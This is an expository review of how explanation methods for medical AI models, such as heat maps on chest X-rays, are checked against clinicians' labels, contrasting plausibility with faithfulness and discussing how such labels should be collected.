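# Validating explanations of medical AI against clinicians' labels

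## Explanation methods and clinicians' labels

Many medical AI models return a prediction, such as the probability that an X-ray shows pneumonia, along with an explanation that marks the pixels, measurements or words behind it. The explanation is usually an attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. An explanation method is a procedure that computes these scores from a trained model. Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods, and two methods can give different attributions for the same prediction. Developers therefore often check an attribution by comparing it with what clinicians consider relevant. The measured match between the two is called agreement.

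Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, give the example of a patient with a pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Their classifier had learned from X-rays and a list of the findings in each, but not the findings' locations. An explanation method turned the classifier's effusion score into a heat map, and a threshold turned the heat map into a region. Radiologists outlined the effusion on the same X-ray by hand. The two regions share only 7.8% of the area they cover together, a ratio known as intersection over union (IoU). Yet the hottest pixel of the heat map lies inside the radiologists' outline, so the explanation counts as a "hit" on a measure that uses only that pixel. Saporta and colleagues concede that it is difficult to know whether the overlap is poor because the classifier relied on something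 other than the effusion or because the method misrepresented a classifier that relied on the effusion.

### How the methods get their scores

The simplest attribution is a gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when one pixel or measurement changes slightly. It fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input: the output rises in step with the input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature in the model gets no credit for having raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

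$$\text{attribution}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the model, x the input and x′ the baseline. With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. The choice of baseline matters in medicine because air looks black on an X-ray, and with a black baseline the formula gives a black pixel a score of zero, even if the darkness is the sign of disease.

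Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it. The user chooses the rule for dividing, and the choice matters a good deal. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* shows the maps that thirteen LRP rules and two versions of a related method produce for one model and one pneumonia X-ray. Several maps concentrate on the opacity in the lower lung, while others put substantial weight on normal anatomy and background. Since the model and X-ray are the same throughout, the differences come from the methods alone.

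Class activation maps are coarser. A convolutional network, long the standard type for images, ends in a stack of feature maps, small grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM in *Grad-CAM*. The method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, averages it into a single weight, adds up the maps using these weights, and sets negative totals to zero. Its predecessor, CAM, took the weights from the network's last layer and so worked only for networks of a particular design. Qiu (2026) writes in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* that both are still the default on chest X-rays. In Qiu's classifiers the grid measures 7 by 7, so one cell covers about 2% of the image, which is more than a typical lung nodule covers. Such a map will fit a tight outline badly whatever the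 classifier has learned.

Other methods change the input and measure the effect on the output, without using the model's internals. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. LIME switches off random sets of features, records the output each time, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as the attribution. SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule for dividing shared costs. It adds the features one by one, in different orders, and credits each with its average effect on the output. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* describes LIME and SHAP as model-agnostic, meaning they work with any model that accepts repeated queries. The drawback, which Sundararajan and colleagues raise for Shapley-type methods, is that an input with half its features missing may resemble nothing in the training data, so the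 model's output on it may be an artefact.

Two sound explanation methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two measurements, the baseline for both is 0, and a patient has values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients credits the measurement at 1 with the entire output, because it alone limits the result. The Shapley rule gives each measurement half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. A clinician's ranking might match one of them, but that would not make the other a wrong description of the model.

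Transformers, the networks behind language models and many image models, compute attention weights, which set how much information each word or image patch takes in from each of the others. A developer can display these weights without running a separate explanation procedure, and researchers at first regarded them as a built-in explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) cites work that casts doubt on this, including a demonstration that one model can mimic another's predictions while having attention weights that give a different explanation.

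A language model can also explain its output in words. When a doctor asks why it suggested pneumonia, the reply may cite the fever and the cough. The model generates that reply word by word, like any other text, and nothing in the process guarantees that the fever and the cough led to the suggestion. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes such explanations as highly convincing but questionable as accounts of the model.

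### Diagnostic labels and relevance labels

A diagnostic label is a clinician's statement of what the patient has, and developers use it to train and test the model. A relevance label is a clinician's statement of which parts of the input matter for the diagnosis. Most datasets have many diagnostic labels but few or no relevance labels. ChestX-ray14, a public collection widely used in this literature, holds 112,120 X-rays with diagnostic labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. Only 880 of the images, under 1%, have boxes that show where a finding lies, and the boxes cover eight of the fourteen findings. Without relevance labels, nobody can compute how well an explanation agrees with clinicians. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* presents Grad-CAM maps of tissue images but reports no overlap score because it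 lacks these labels.

Not every diagnosis corresponds to a specific area of the image. Saporta and colleagues left pneumonia out of their comparison because it is a clinical diagnosis, which doctors make using more than the X-ray.

Relevance labels take several forms:

- An outline or a box around the finding, as in the effusion example.
- A point. Saporta and colleagues also had radiologists mark the single spot most representative of each finding.
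- A ranking of features, for models that work on measurements. For heart disease a cardiologist might put blood pressure and cholesterol near the top.
- A rating of a finished explanation. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists scored the usefulness of heat maps from 1 to 5.
- Marked text, meaning the words or sentences in a clinical note that support the diagnosis.
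- Recorded gaze. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) sets eye-tracking data from radiologists reading chest X-rays against Grad-CAM maps.
- A region that medical knowledge, for instance a guideline, fixes in advance. For recordings of heart sounds, *Are Artificial Intelligence Models Listening Like Cardiologists?* uses phases of the heartbeat: the two normal heart sounds for healthy recordings, and the systolic and diastolic phases for a class of abnormal ones.

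Unlike the other forms of label, a rating applies only to the explanation the clinician saw. A study therefore has to plan for new ratings whenever it adds a method, whereas the same outline can serve for any number of methods.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well an explanation fits what people expect, and researchers usually measure it by agreement with relevance labels. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg urge researchers to keep the two apart and state which one they are evaluating. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) call plausibility "coherence" and faithfulness "correctness". *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration for assessing medical devices,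 keeps "plausibility" but calls faithfulness "fidelity". In its example, a heat map for pneumonia is plausible if it highlights the areas of the lung where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease.

A faithful explanation can be implausible. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using the same approach as several models published that year. The positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from a single American hospital. The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the laterality marker (the small label at the edge of an X-ray that shows which side is left or right), which no radiologist would outline as a sign of COVID-19.

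DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the classifiers used the marker by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. Adding a marker of the style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. The change was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The heat maps were therefore right, at least about the marker. The problem was that the classifiers had learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the diagnostic label in the data but isn't a sign of the disease.

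Heat maps that highlight markers are not always accompanied by such a test. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, show heat maps centred on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. One hospital system in their data had a pneumonia rate of 34.2% and another 1.2%, so a token that identifies the hospital would help a pneumonia classifier a great deal. But the maps explain a different network, trained to identify the hospital. They show that the token identifies the source of the image, but not how far the pneumonia classifier relied on it.

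The reverse case, an explanation that is plausible but not at all faithful, is easy to create. In the pneumothorax study, ten of the 160 images had artificial heat maps that the researchers built from existing outlines of the collapsed lung. These maps agree well with the outlines but contain no information about the classifier, because it was not used to make them.

### How common the comparison is

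Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at major computer science conferences. A third of the papers offered only hand-picked examples as evidence, and 181 (58%) included some quantitative evaluation. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) cite the review's finding that 68 of those 181 papers (37.6%) measured plausibility, more than measured any of the other eleven criteria. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) The papers come from AI research in general, so this percentage is not an estimate for medical AI. About a fifth of the reviewed papers ran a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies recruited experts in the relevant field.

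Medical papers also compare explanations with clinicians' judgments, and some report high scores. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and the lesions radiologists marked on 912 scans. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps from correctly classified chest X-rays at an average of 4.39 out of 5, but noticed attention to image artefacts in 9% of the maps.

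When a heat map marks a tumour that clinicians also labelled, the high score may be evidence that the classifier relies on the tumour, or it may show only that the map marks the right anatomy, which it can do whatever the classifier relies on. Low scores are also ambiguous because, according to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), people cannot confidently tell whether an unexpected explanation comes from a flawed model or a faulty explanation method. Researchers dispute whether plausibility should be a criterion at all because they disagree about whether a match with clinicians' labels shows that an explanation is true of the model or only that it fits medical knowledge.

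## What agreement with clinicians can show

An agreement score, such as the low overlap in the pleural effusion example, depends on what the classifier learned, how well the explanation method shows it, and how good the outline is. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the classifier or the explanation method caused the low overlap. An outline can also be too narrow, since radiologists also use the anatomy around a lesion, as Lago and colleagues point out. They suggest comparing heat maps with both the lesion and the surrounding area.

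An evaluator can draw a conclusion about the explanation method, the model or the labels only by knowing the other two or holding them fixed. Testing whether a method is faithful requires a model whose reasons are already clear, while learning what a model relies on requires a method that has already passed tests of faithfulness. Both require reliable labels. It is best to have such a model or method before paying radiologists for outlines, because more outlines make the score more precise without showing whether the model or the method is responsible for it.

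### Four combinations of model and method

Suppose the clinicians' labels are accurate but possibly incomplete. The agreement score can still be high or low, whether the model relies on clinical signs or a shortcut and whether or not the explanation method is faithful to the model.

| Model relies on | Method | If agreement is high | If agreement is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical signs | Faithful | The map shows the signs that the model uses | The map is too coarse, or the model uses valid signs that clinicians did not mark |
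| Clinical signs | Unfaithful | The map marks the right anatomy by coincidence | The map makes a sound model look unsound |
| A shortcut | Faithful | The shortcut lies inside the marked region | The map shows the shortcut |
| A shortcut | Unfaithful | The map makes an unsound model look sound | The map shows neither the shortcut nor the disease |

The most dangerous outcome is an unfaithful map that agrees with clinicians while the model uses a shortcut, because the map gives nobody a reason to investigate. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who consults a model that predicts reoffending and believes its explanation.

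A faithful map can also agree with clinicians when the model uses a shortcut. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain predicts the diagnosis. Part of the drain may lie inside the radiologist's outline of the collapse, so a map that correctly shows the model relying on the drain could score well.

Low agreement between a faithful method's explanations and clinicians' labels doesn't always mean the model is using a shortcut either. *Position: XAI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* cites results in which popular methods systematically give importance to features that are statistically independent of what the model predicts. Such features can still help the model predict. For instance, a model might subtract the background brightness of a scan to measure the brightness of a lesion. The background is unrelated to the disease, and no radiologist would outline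 it, but the model needs it to measure the lesion correctly.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, set out the same four combinations. They predict a score for three of them and call the fourth, an unfaithful explanation of a model with implausible reasons, uncertain. They expect a low score when an unfaithful method explains a model with plausible reasons, which seems too optimistic. As they note, an edge detector, which traces the contours in any image and ignores the model, would do well on the measure based only on whether the hottest pixel falls inside the labelled region. Medical images also have prominent structures, and a method that highlights them will often highlight the labelled region.

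Wang and Wang's main experiment shows that agreement can collapse while the explanation stays exact. They trained a linear classifier to recognise handwritten digits. In such a model each pixel's contribution to a score is its value times its weight, so the true attribution is known. They drew boxes around the digits and counted how often the pixel with the largest contribution fell inside the box. They then changed the weight of the top-left corner pixel by the same amount for every digit, enough to make that pixel the largest contributor in every image. The share of hits fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy stayed at 79.51% because the scores for all the digits rose equally. The attribution was a correct account of the score both before and after the change. One could object that an explanation of why the model predicted a 7 rather than a 1 would leave out the corner pixel, since it never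 affects which digit scores highest.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how little an evaluator can learn from a high agreement score. The evaluator thinks that an explanation method has a 0.5 probability of being faithful, and that the model uses clinical signs with probability 0.7 and a shortcut with probability 0.3. If the method is faithful, the probability of high agreement is 0.8 when the model uses clinical signs and 0.1 when it uses a shortcut. If the method is unfaithful, the probability of high agreement is 0.6 whatever the model uses, because the method highlights prominent anatomy.

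Write F for a faithful method, U for an unfaithful one and H for high agreement. A faithful method gives high agreement with probability

$$P(H\mid F) = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59$$

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the method is faithful, once the evaluator has seen the high score:

$$P(F\mid H) = \frac{P(F)\,P(H\mid F)}{P(F)\,P(H\mid F) + P(U)\,P(H\mid U)} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.59}{0.5 \times 0.59 + 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.50$$

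High agreement leaves the evaluator's probability that the method is faithful at about 0.50, where it began, because an unfaithful method is almost exactly as likely to produce high agreement (0.60) as a faithful one (0.59).

Now suppose the evaluator adds controls, such as checking that the agreement disappears after scrambling the model's learned parameters, and counts agreement as high only if it passes them. If the controls cut the 0.6 to 0.1 and leave the other figures alone, the result is

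$$P(F\mid H) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.59}{0.5 \times 0.59 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

The controls are worth having even if they reject some faithful maps. If they also lower the 0.8 to 0.6, the probability is still about 0.82.

If the evaluator believes the model probably uses a shortcut, high agreement with clinicians is evidence against the explanation method. Suppose there are no controls and the evaluator puts the probability that the model uses clinical signs at 0.3 instead of 0.7. A high score then lowers the probability that the method is faithful from 0.50 to about 0.34, because a faithful map of such a model would usually disagree with the clinicians.

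Clinicians' labels are much more informative about a model when someone has tested the explanation method first. With the original figures and no controls, the score raises the probability that the model uses clinical signs from 0.70 to 0.82. If the evaluator had known beforehand that the method was faithful, a high score would have raised the probability to 0.95 and a low score would have lowered it to 0.34.

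Poor labels change the inputs to this calculation. Careless outlines lower the 0.8, and the 0.1 rises if clinicians mark the feature that the model uses as a shortcut.

### The case against plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful would not need the explanation. They also reject the use of reference answers that people provide, because those answers reflect what the model should do, and an explanation should be as accurate for the model's wrong predictions as for its right ones.

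Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, add an ethical objection. Whoever gives an explanation aims partly to persuade, whereas the person receiving it wants to understand how the model reached its decision. The paper illustrates this conflict with an invented review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. The model uses a selector to pick out words and a classifier that receives only those words. In the training data, "Iran" goes with negative reviews more strongly than "disappointed" does. But the developers also trained the selector to pick the words that people mark as reasons, and people avoid marking "Iran". The selector therefore picks "disappointed" whenever "Iran" has tipped it towards a negative verdict. The highlighted word matches human labels and is the only word the classifier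 received, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would turn the prediction positive.

The most detailed case against the criterion comes from medical imaging. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh recommend that developers stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. They compare an explanation method to a microscope or an MRI scanner, because its purpose is to make something visible, in this case the model's decision process. An explanation is therefore correct if it matches what the classifier did, whether or not the classifier's prediction matches the patient's condition. People judge each other's explanations against common knowledge, and they think developers have carried this habit over to machines, which do not share that knowledge. A clinician's outline is a reasonable standard for what the model should have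 used, but it cannot be used to check what the model did use.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh use a causal diagram to argue that plausibility can't indicate faithfulness. In the diagram, once the explanation is fixed, its plausibility depends only on what clinicians think, and its faithfulness only on the model. Their conclusion follows only if what clinicians know and what the model learned are unrelated, which is doubtful for a model trained on clinicians' diagnoses of a disease with visible signs. In the worked example, the two are connected by the 0.7 probability that the model uses clinical signs, which is enough to make agreement informative when the controls are good. They are right that a match with clinicians doesn't prove faithfulness, but their diagram doesn't show that it can never be evidence of it.

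Jin, Li and Hamarneh also consider two ways a developer might try to raise the score. If the developer keeps the explanation method and trains the model to produce more plausible explanations, the model may learn the features that clinicians use and its predictions may improve, but the method is no better than before. If the developer keeps the model and picks the method with the most plausible explanations, the model makes the same mistakes, but the explanations become more convincing for right and wrong predictions alike. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction "misleading".

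Misleading explanations matter because people usually take a convincing explanation as a sign that the conclusion is true. Explanation methods do nothing to ensure that convincing explanations come with correct conclusions. A doctor who accepts the AI's suggestions when the explanation looks good may therefore accept wrong suggestions as readily as right ones. Jin, Li and Hamarneh prove that, in this situation, the doctor and the AI together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

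An invented example shows why. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%, and the doctor is equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong. If the doctor accepts 75% of suggestions regardless of whether they are correct and decides the rest alone, the team's accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 87.5%, a weighted average of the two. Now suppose the doctor still accepts 75% overall, but 80% of the right suggestions and only 30% of the wrong ones. Accepted suggestions contribute 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percentage points of correct decisions. The doctor gets 80% of the remaining quarter of cases right, adding 20 points. The team's accuracy is then 92%, higher than the AI's 90%. Explanations help here only if they look worse when the AI is wrong. The proof assumes that the doctor either accepts the suggestion or ignores it completely, which Jin, Li and Hamarneh acknowledge is a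 simplification.

They also argue that an explanation doesn't have to be plausible for people to understand it. In one of their examples, a classifier recognises a bee by the flower it sits on. A heat map over the flower, with a caption naming the flower, is implausible as a way to identify a bee, but it makes the model's reasoning clear.

### The evidence on wrong predictions

The June 2024 version of the paper (revised again in May 2025) draws on several of its authors' own studies. In one, 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumours on 25 brain MRIs as high or low. For each scan, they gave a first judgement, saw the AI's grade with a heat map, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed.

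This fits the idea that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept a suggestion, but the study can't establish it. A doctor who agreed with the AI may have reached the same grade without its help, and the researchers could not separate those doctors from the ones it persuaded. A doctor who already agrees with the AI may also rate its heat map more generously. Jin, Li and Hamarneh still found an effect after adjusting for how easy each scan was, but that adjustment doesn't account for the doctor's first opinion.

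In a second analysis, which involved no doctors, the researchers trained five versions of a tumour-grading network that differed only in their random starting values. They tested each version on the same 74 cases and explained the resulting 370 predictions with 16 methods. They measured plausibility as the share of a heat map's salient features that fell inside the tumour outline. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced a larger percentage of misleading explanations, and the correlation was strong. Some of this correlation follows almost by definition, because a method that puts more of every map inside the tumour will also do so when the prediction is wrong. It is still a problem for anyone who chooses a method by its average plausibility. The methods also differed in faithfulness. The same tendency appeared among the five methods with similarly high faithfulness, but five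 were too few for a statistical test.

Plausibility would be a safer criterion if explanations of wrong predictions were less plausible. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, found no statistically significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions in two tasks, grading brain tumours and classifying knee lesions on MRI. The brain tumour networks were about 89% accurate, so roughly 40 of 370 predictions were wrong, and the comparison could have missed a modest difference with so few errors.

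The tumour task also makes a difference hard to find. The tumour is in the same place whether its grade is high or low, so a network can use exactly the right region and still get the grade wrong, and comparing its map with an outline of the tumour can't reveal that kind of error. The result might not carry over to a task such as detecting an effusion, where a false alarm means there is no real finding for the map to overlap.

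Another of the group's studies, also on brain tumour grading, measured decision quality by the probability that the model assigned to the correct grade. Across 16 methods, the correlation between plausibility and decision quality was around 0.3 to 0.4. This is compatible with the comparison of right and wrong predictions, because a weak trend across all levels of probability can disappear when predictions are sorted into two groups. For ordinary linear correlation, 0.4 means that plausibility accounts for about 16% of the variation in decision quality, which is too little for a doctor to rely on when deciding whether to overrule the AI in a particular case. The group also evaluated 16 heat-map algorithms in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, which included a clinician user study, and likewise concluded that the algorithms failed to correctly indicate decision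 quality or the model's decision process.

### Reasons to keep measuring agreement

Other researchers accept that plausibility and faithfulness are different and measure both. Lago and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration researchers, propose four criteria for explanations in medical devices:

- Consistency: small changes to the input, such as noise or a slight rotation, should leave the explanation much the same.
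- Plausibility: the explanation should match what experts marked.
- Fidelity: the explanation should be faithful to the model.
- Usefulness: the explanation should help a clinician to do the task better or faster.

Lago and colleagues test for these criteria in the order given. Consistency comes first because an inconsistent explanation is unreliable whatever it shows. Usefulness comes last because testing it requires studies with medical professionals, and the earlier tests can filter out poor explanations before those professionals review them. They set no pass marks, which must be defined and justified for each application.

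Their demonstration shows how to hold the labels and the model fixed. They used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Software generated the images, so the exact position of each lesion was known and the labels could not be wrong. Two methods explained the predictions of a single detection model. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network and records the effect, while Eigen CAM extracts the dominant pattern from the network's feature maps. Ablation CAM matched the lesions significantly better, and only the explanation method could account for the gap. Ablation CAM also scored higher on fidelity, so the two criteria agreed here, but one comparison of two methods is weak evidence that they usually will.

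The order of the tests is open to criticism. Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A heat map that marks this background has low plausibility but high fidelity. If evaluators discard explanations that fail on plausibility before they test fidelity, they will throw out the map that would have revealed the flaw. A 2026 framework from the *American Journal of Roentgenology* starts with technical robustness and only then matches explanations to the clinical task. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* reports the framework's warning that explanations which look persuasive but fail sanity checks can undermine safe use. Testing fidelity before plausibility, or testing both on every method, makes sense for an evaluator who wants to find shortcuts.

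Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility in their list of criteria because it makes people more willing to accept an explanation and helps them interpret it. They disagree most sharply with Jin, Li and Hamarneh on this point, although both groups expect people to accept plausible explanations more readily. Whether this greater acceptance is a benefit depends on how often the model is right and whether its explanations look different when it is wrong.

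A less controversial use of agreement is to audit a model, with the explanation method held fixed. Wang and Wang argue that when an explanation conflicts with prior knowledge, the model is at fault, and that the purpose of explanations is to find such conflicts. This is certainly correct for their linear classifier, because the attribution is exact. With a deep network, the auditor first needs evidence that the explanation method is faithful, and Wang and Wang say that existing techniques can't establish this directly. Without that evidence, a conflict is a reason to investigate the model, for example by altering the highlighted feature, but it doesn't yet show that the model is at fault.

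Developers can also use clinicians' labels during training, by penalising a model when its explanations stray from the marked region. Jin, Li and Hamarneh accept that this may improve the model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares several such training objectives, which use a gradient-based attribution as the training signal, and explains the resulting models with six methods. Agreement improved most reliably when the explanation method was also gradient-based, and less reliably when it altered the input or fitted a simple substitute model. The objectives that most improved the models' behaviour were not necessarily the ones that most improved plausibility. If agreement rises after such training, a developer should therefore check it with a different type of method and test separately whether the model's behaviour has changed.

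Even Jin, Li and Hamarneh use plausibility as an intermediate step towards measuring usefulness. They ask whether it varies with something the user needs to know, rather than rewarding high plausibility in itself. If doctors use explanations to catch the AI's errors, plausibility should be high for right predictions and low for wrong ones, and the evaluator reports the correlation between plausibility and correctness. If the goal is to detect bias, plausibility should drop when the model uses a biased feature. Researchers can then screen many methods by computer before they recruit doctors, whose decisions remain the final test.

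### Choosing a claim to test

The narrowest claim is that an explanation matches what clinicians consider relevant. Testing it requires relevance labels and two comparisons: how well a second, independent group of clinicians agrees with the same labels (the human benchmark), and how well an attribution made without the model would agree with them (the chance baseline). A good result supports the claim that the explanation is plausible, but does not establish anything about the model.

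Before claiming that the model relies on clinical signs, an evaluator must test the explanation method's faithfulness on that model and check the claim directly. For example, DeGrave and colleagues swapped laterality markers to confirm what their COVID-19 heat maps showed. The labels should cover every sign that a competent clinician would accept, or the evaluator may mistake a valid sign for a shortcut.

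A claim that an explanation is faithful needs evidence from the model itself. The evaluator can change the features the explanation ranks highly and see whether the output changes, or try the method on a model whose reasons are known in advance. Clinicians' labels are optional, and they help only if the test includes controls that an unfaithful method would fail. Researchers should also state the scope of the claim. Jacovi and Goldberg think a completely faithful explanation will probably never exist, and ask researchers to report how faithful a method is for a given task or type of input.

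Developers who want to show that one explanation method is better than another, as they often do, have to test both on the same model and the same cases. A higher agreement score then establishes only that one method is more plausible, and the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Jin, Li and Hamarneh compared twelve methods on the brain and knee tasks and found that average plausibility on one task was only moderately correlated with average plausibility on the other. Scores were also significantly lower for the knee networks, which were about 70% accurate, than for the brain networks.

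To test whether explanations help clinicians, researchers need a clearly defined task. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* recommends describing it as a decision problem: a person chooses an action without knowing the true state of the world, and a scoring rule scores each action in each state. In tumour grading, the action could be the grade the doctor assigns and the state could be the grade pathologists later establish, with a heavier penalty for missing a high-grade tumour. Doctors then work on the same kinds of cases with and without the explanation. They see the AI's prediction either way, so that any difference in their scores can be attributed to the explanation. The test set must include enough wrong predictions to show whether doctors catch them.

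Even a clear benefit in such a study would not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

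## Collecting the labels

Clinicians' answers depend on what the evaluator asks them, what they can see and whether they have already seen the model's explanation. The evaluator has to decide all three before collecting labels, because no scoring method can correct for them afterwards.

### The question

To check whether a model relies on clinical signs, an evaluator should ask clinicians, "Which parts of this X-ray matter for the diagnosis?" Asking "Which parts would you expect the model to use?" has them guess about the model, and a radiologist who has read about shortcuts might reasonably point to the laterality marker. Such guesses are useful for studying what users believe about a model.

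The evaluator must also decide how much the clinicians will know about the patient. *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* (Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues, 2021) describes EGD-CXR, a set of 1,083 chest X-rays that one radiologist read while a device tracked his eyes. He knew only that the images came from an emergency department, whereas the radiologists who wrote the original hospital reports also had some clinical information. He named pneumonia and heart failure much less often than they did, but his reports were consistent with theirs on findings visible in the image, such as lung opacity. If a model receives only the image, clinicians should label from the image alone. Otherwise they may outline a faint opacity because they know the patient has a fever.

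Asking doctors to mark relevant features also misses part of how they reason. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) gave eight physicians ten reports of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The physicians had to choose between an epileptic seizure, a faint and a psychogenic seizure, and explain the choice in their own words. Some listed symptoms, which an evaluator could easily turn into relevance labels. But they also frequently ruled out the other diagnoses or called the case typical. Evaluators should therefore tell doctors whether to mark evidence against the alternatives, including normal findings.

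### The form of the answer

An outline shows the extent of a finding, while a point shows only where it is. A ranking forces clinicians to separate features they may consider equally important, while a score for each feature allows ties. Recording how sure the clinician is lets an evaluator choose a certainty cut-off later or check whether the results depend on it. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), radiologists chose findings from a list, drew an ellipse around each, and rated their certainty in it on a five-level scale, from under 10% to over 90%. They could attach two labels to one ellipse if the same sign might be evidence for either.

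Labels can describe each patient or the task as a whole. Ranking the risk factors for heart disease once takes a cardiologist little time, and the ranking can be compared with attributions averaged over many patients. But the ranking is a poor standard for judging a single explanation. Blood pressure may rank first overall, for example, but it can't explain why a patient with normal blood pressure is at high risk.

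### Before or after seeing the explanation

If clinicians label cases before seeing any explanations, their labels are independent of the explanation method. Seeing a heat map first can pull their judgement towards it (anchoring). A radiologist may look harder at the highlighted area, accept a region they would never have drawn, and overlook a sign that the map doesn't highlight. Seeing the model's diagnosis first can have the same effect.

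Ratings can still measure things that outlines cannot, such as whether an explanation is clear. An evaluator who needs both should collect the labels first and lock them before showing anything from the model. Liedeker and colleagues did this by asking each physician for a diagnosis and explanation before showing the AI's. Raters should not know which method produced which explanation. The evaluator should also mix in some explanations made without the model, like the artificial heat maps in the pneumothorax study.

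The wording of the rating question matters too, because a high plausibility rating doesn't show that doctors would use an explanation. Liedeker and colleagues showed physicians three types of explanation for each case. One named two features that supported the diagnosis, one described changes that would have led to a different diagnosis, and one gave reasons to rule out the alternatives. Physicians found the supporting features the most plausible, but they mostly gave all three types low ratings when asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague. In interviews they said that they had no information about how reliable the explanations and predictions were, and that they disliked getting the same form of argument for every case, however complex.

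Even the plausibility ratings need careful interpretation, because the physicians rated a filtered version of LIME's output. LIME picked the two supporting features, but if experts had not already listed a feature as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a listed feature that LIME had ranked lower. This was bound to make the output look more plausible than the original.

### Outlines, gaze and guidelines

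An outline reflects an expert's deliberate judgement but takes time to draw, whereas an eye tracker could record gaze during ordinary work. The REFLACX dataset has both for the same readings, so Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues could compare them. They turned each radiologist's fixations (the moments when the eye rests on one spot) into a heat map, giving longer fixations more weight, and correlated it pixel by pixel with the ellipses the radiologist had drawn. The average correlation was 0.380. A baseline map, made by averaging the gaze over all the X-rays and fitted to the position of each patient's chest, had a correlation of 0.326 with the ellipses.

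Gaze contains information about the individual patient's abnormality, but most of the match comes from where radiologists look on any chest X-ray. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Five radiologists each read the same 41 X-rays and looked longest at the central areas containing the lungs and heart. An attribution that favours the middle of the chest would match their gaze fairly well whatever the model had learned. The chance baseline for gaze should therefore be an average gaze map, which is much harder to beat than random pixels.

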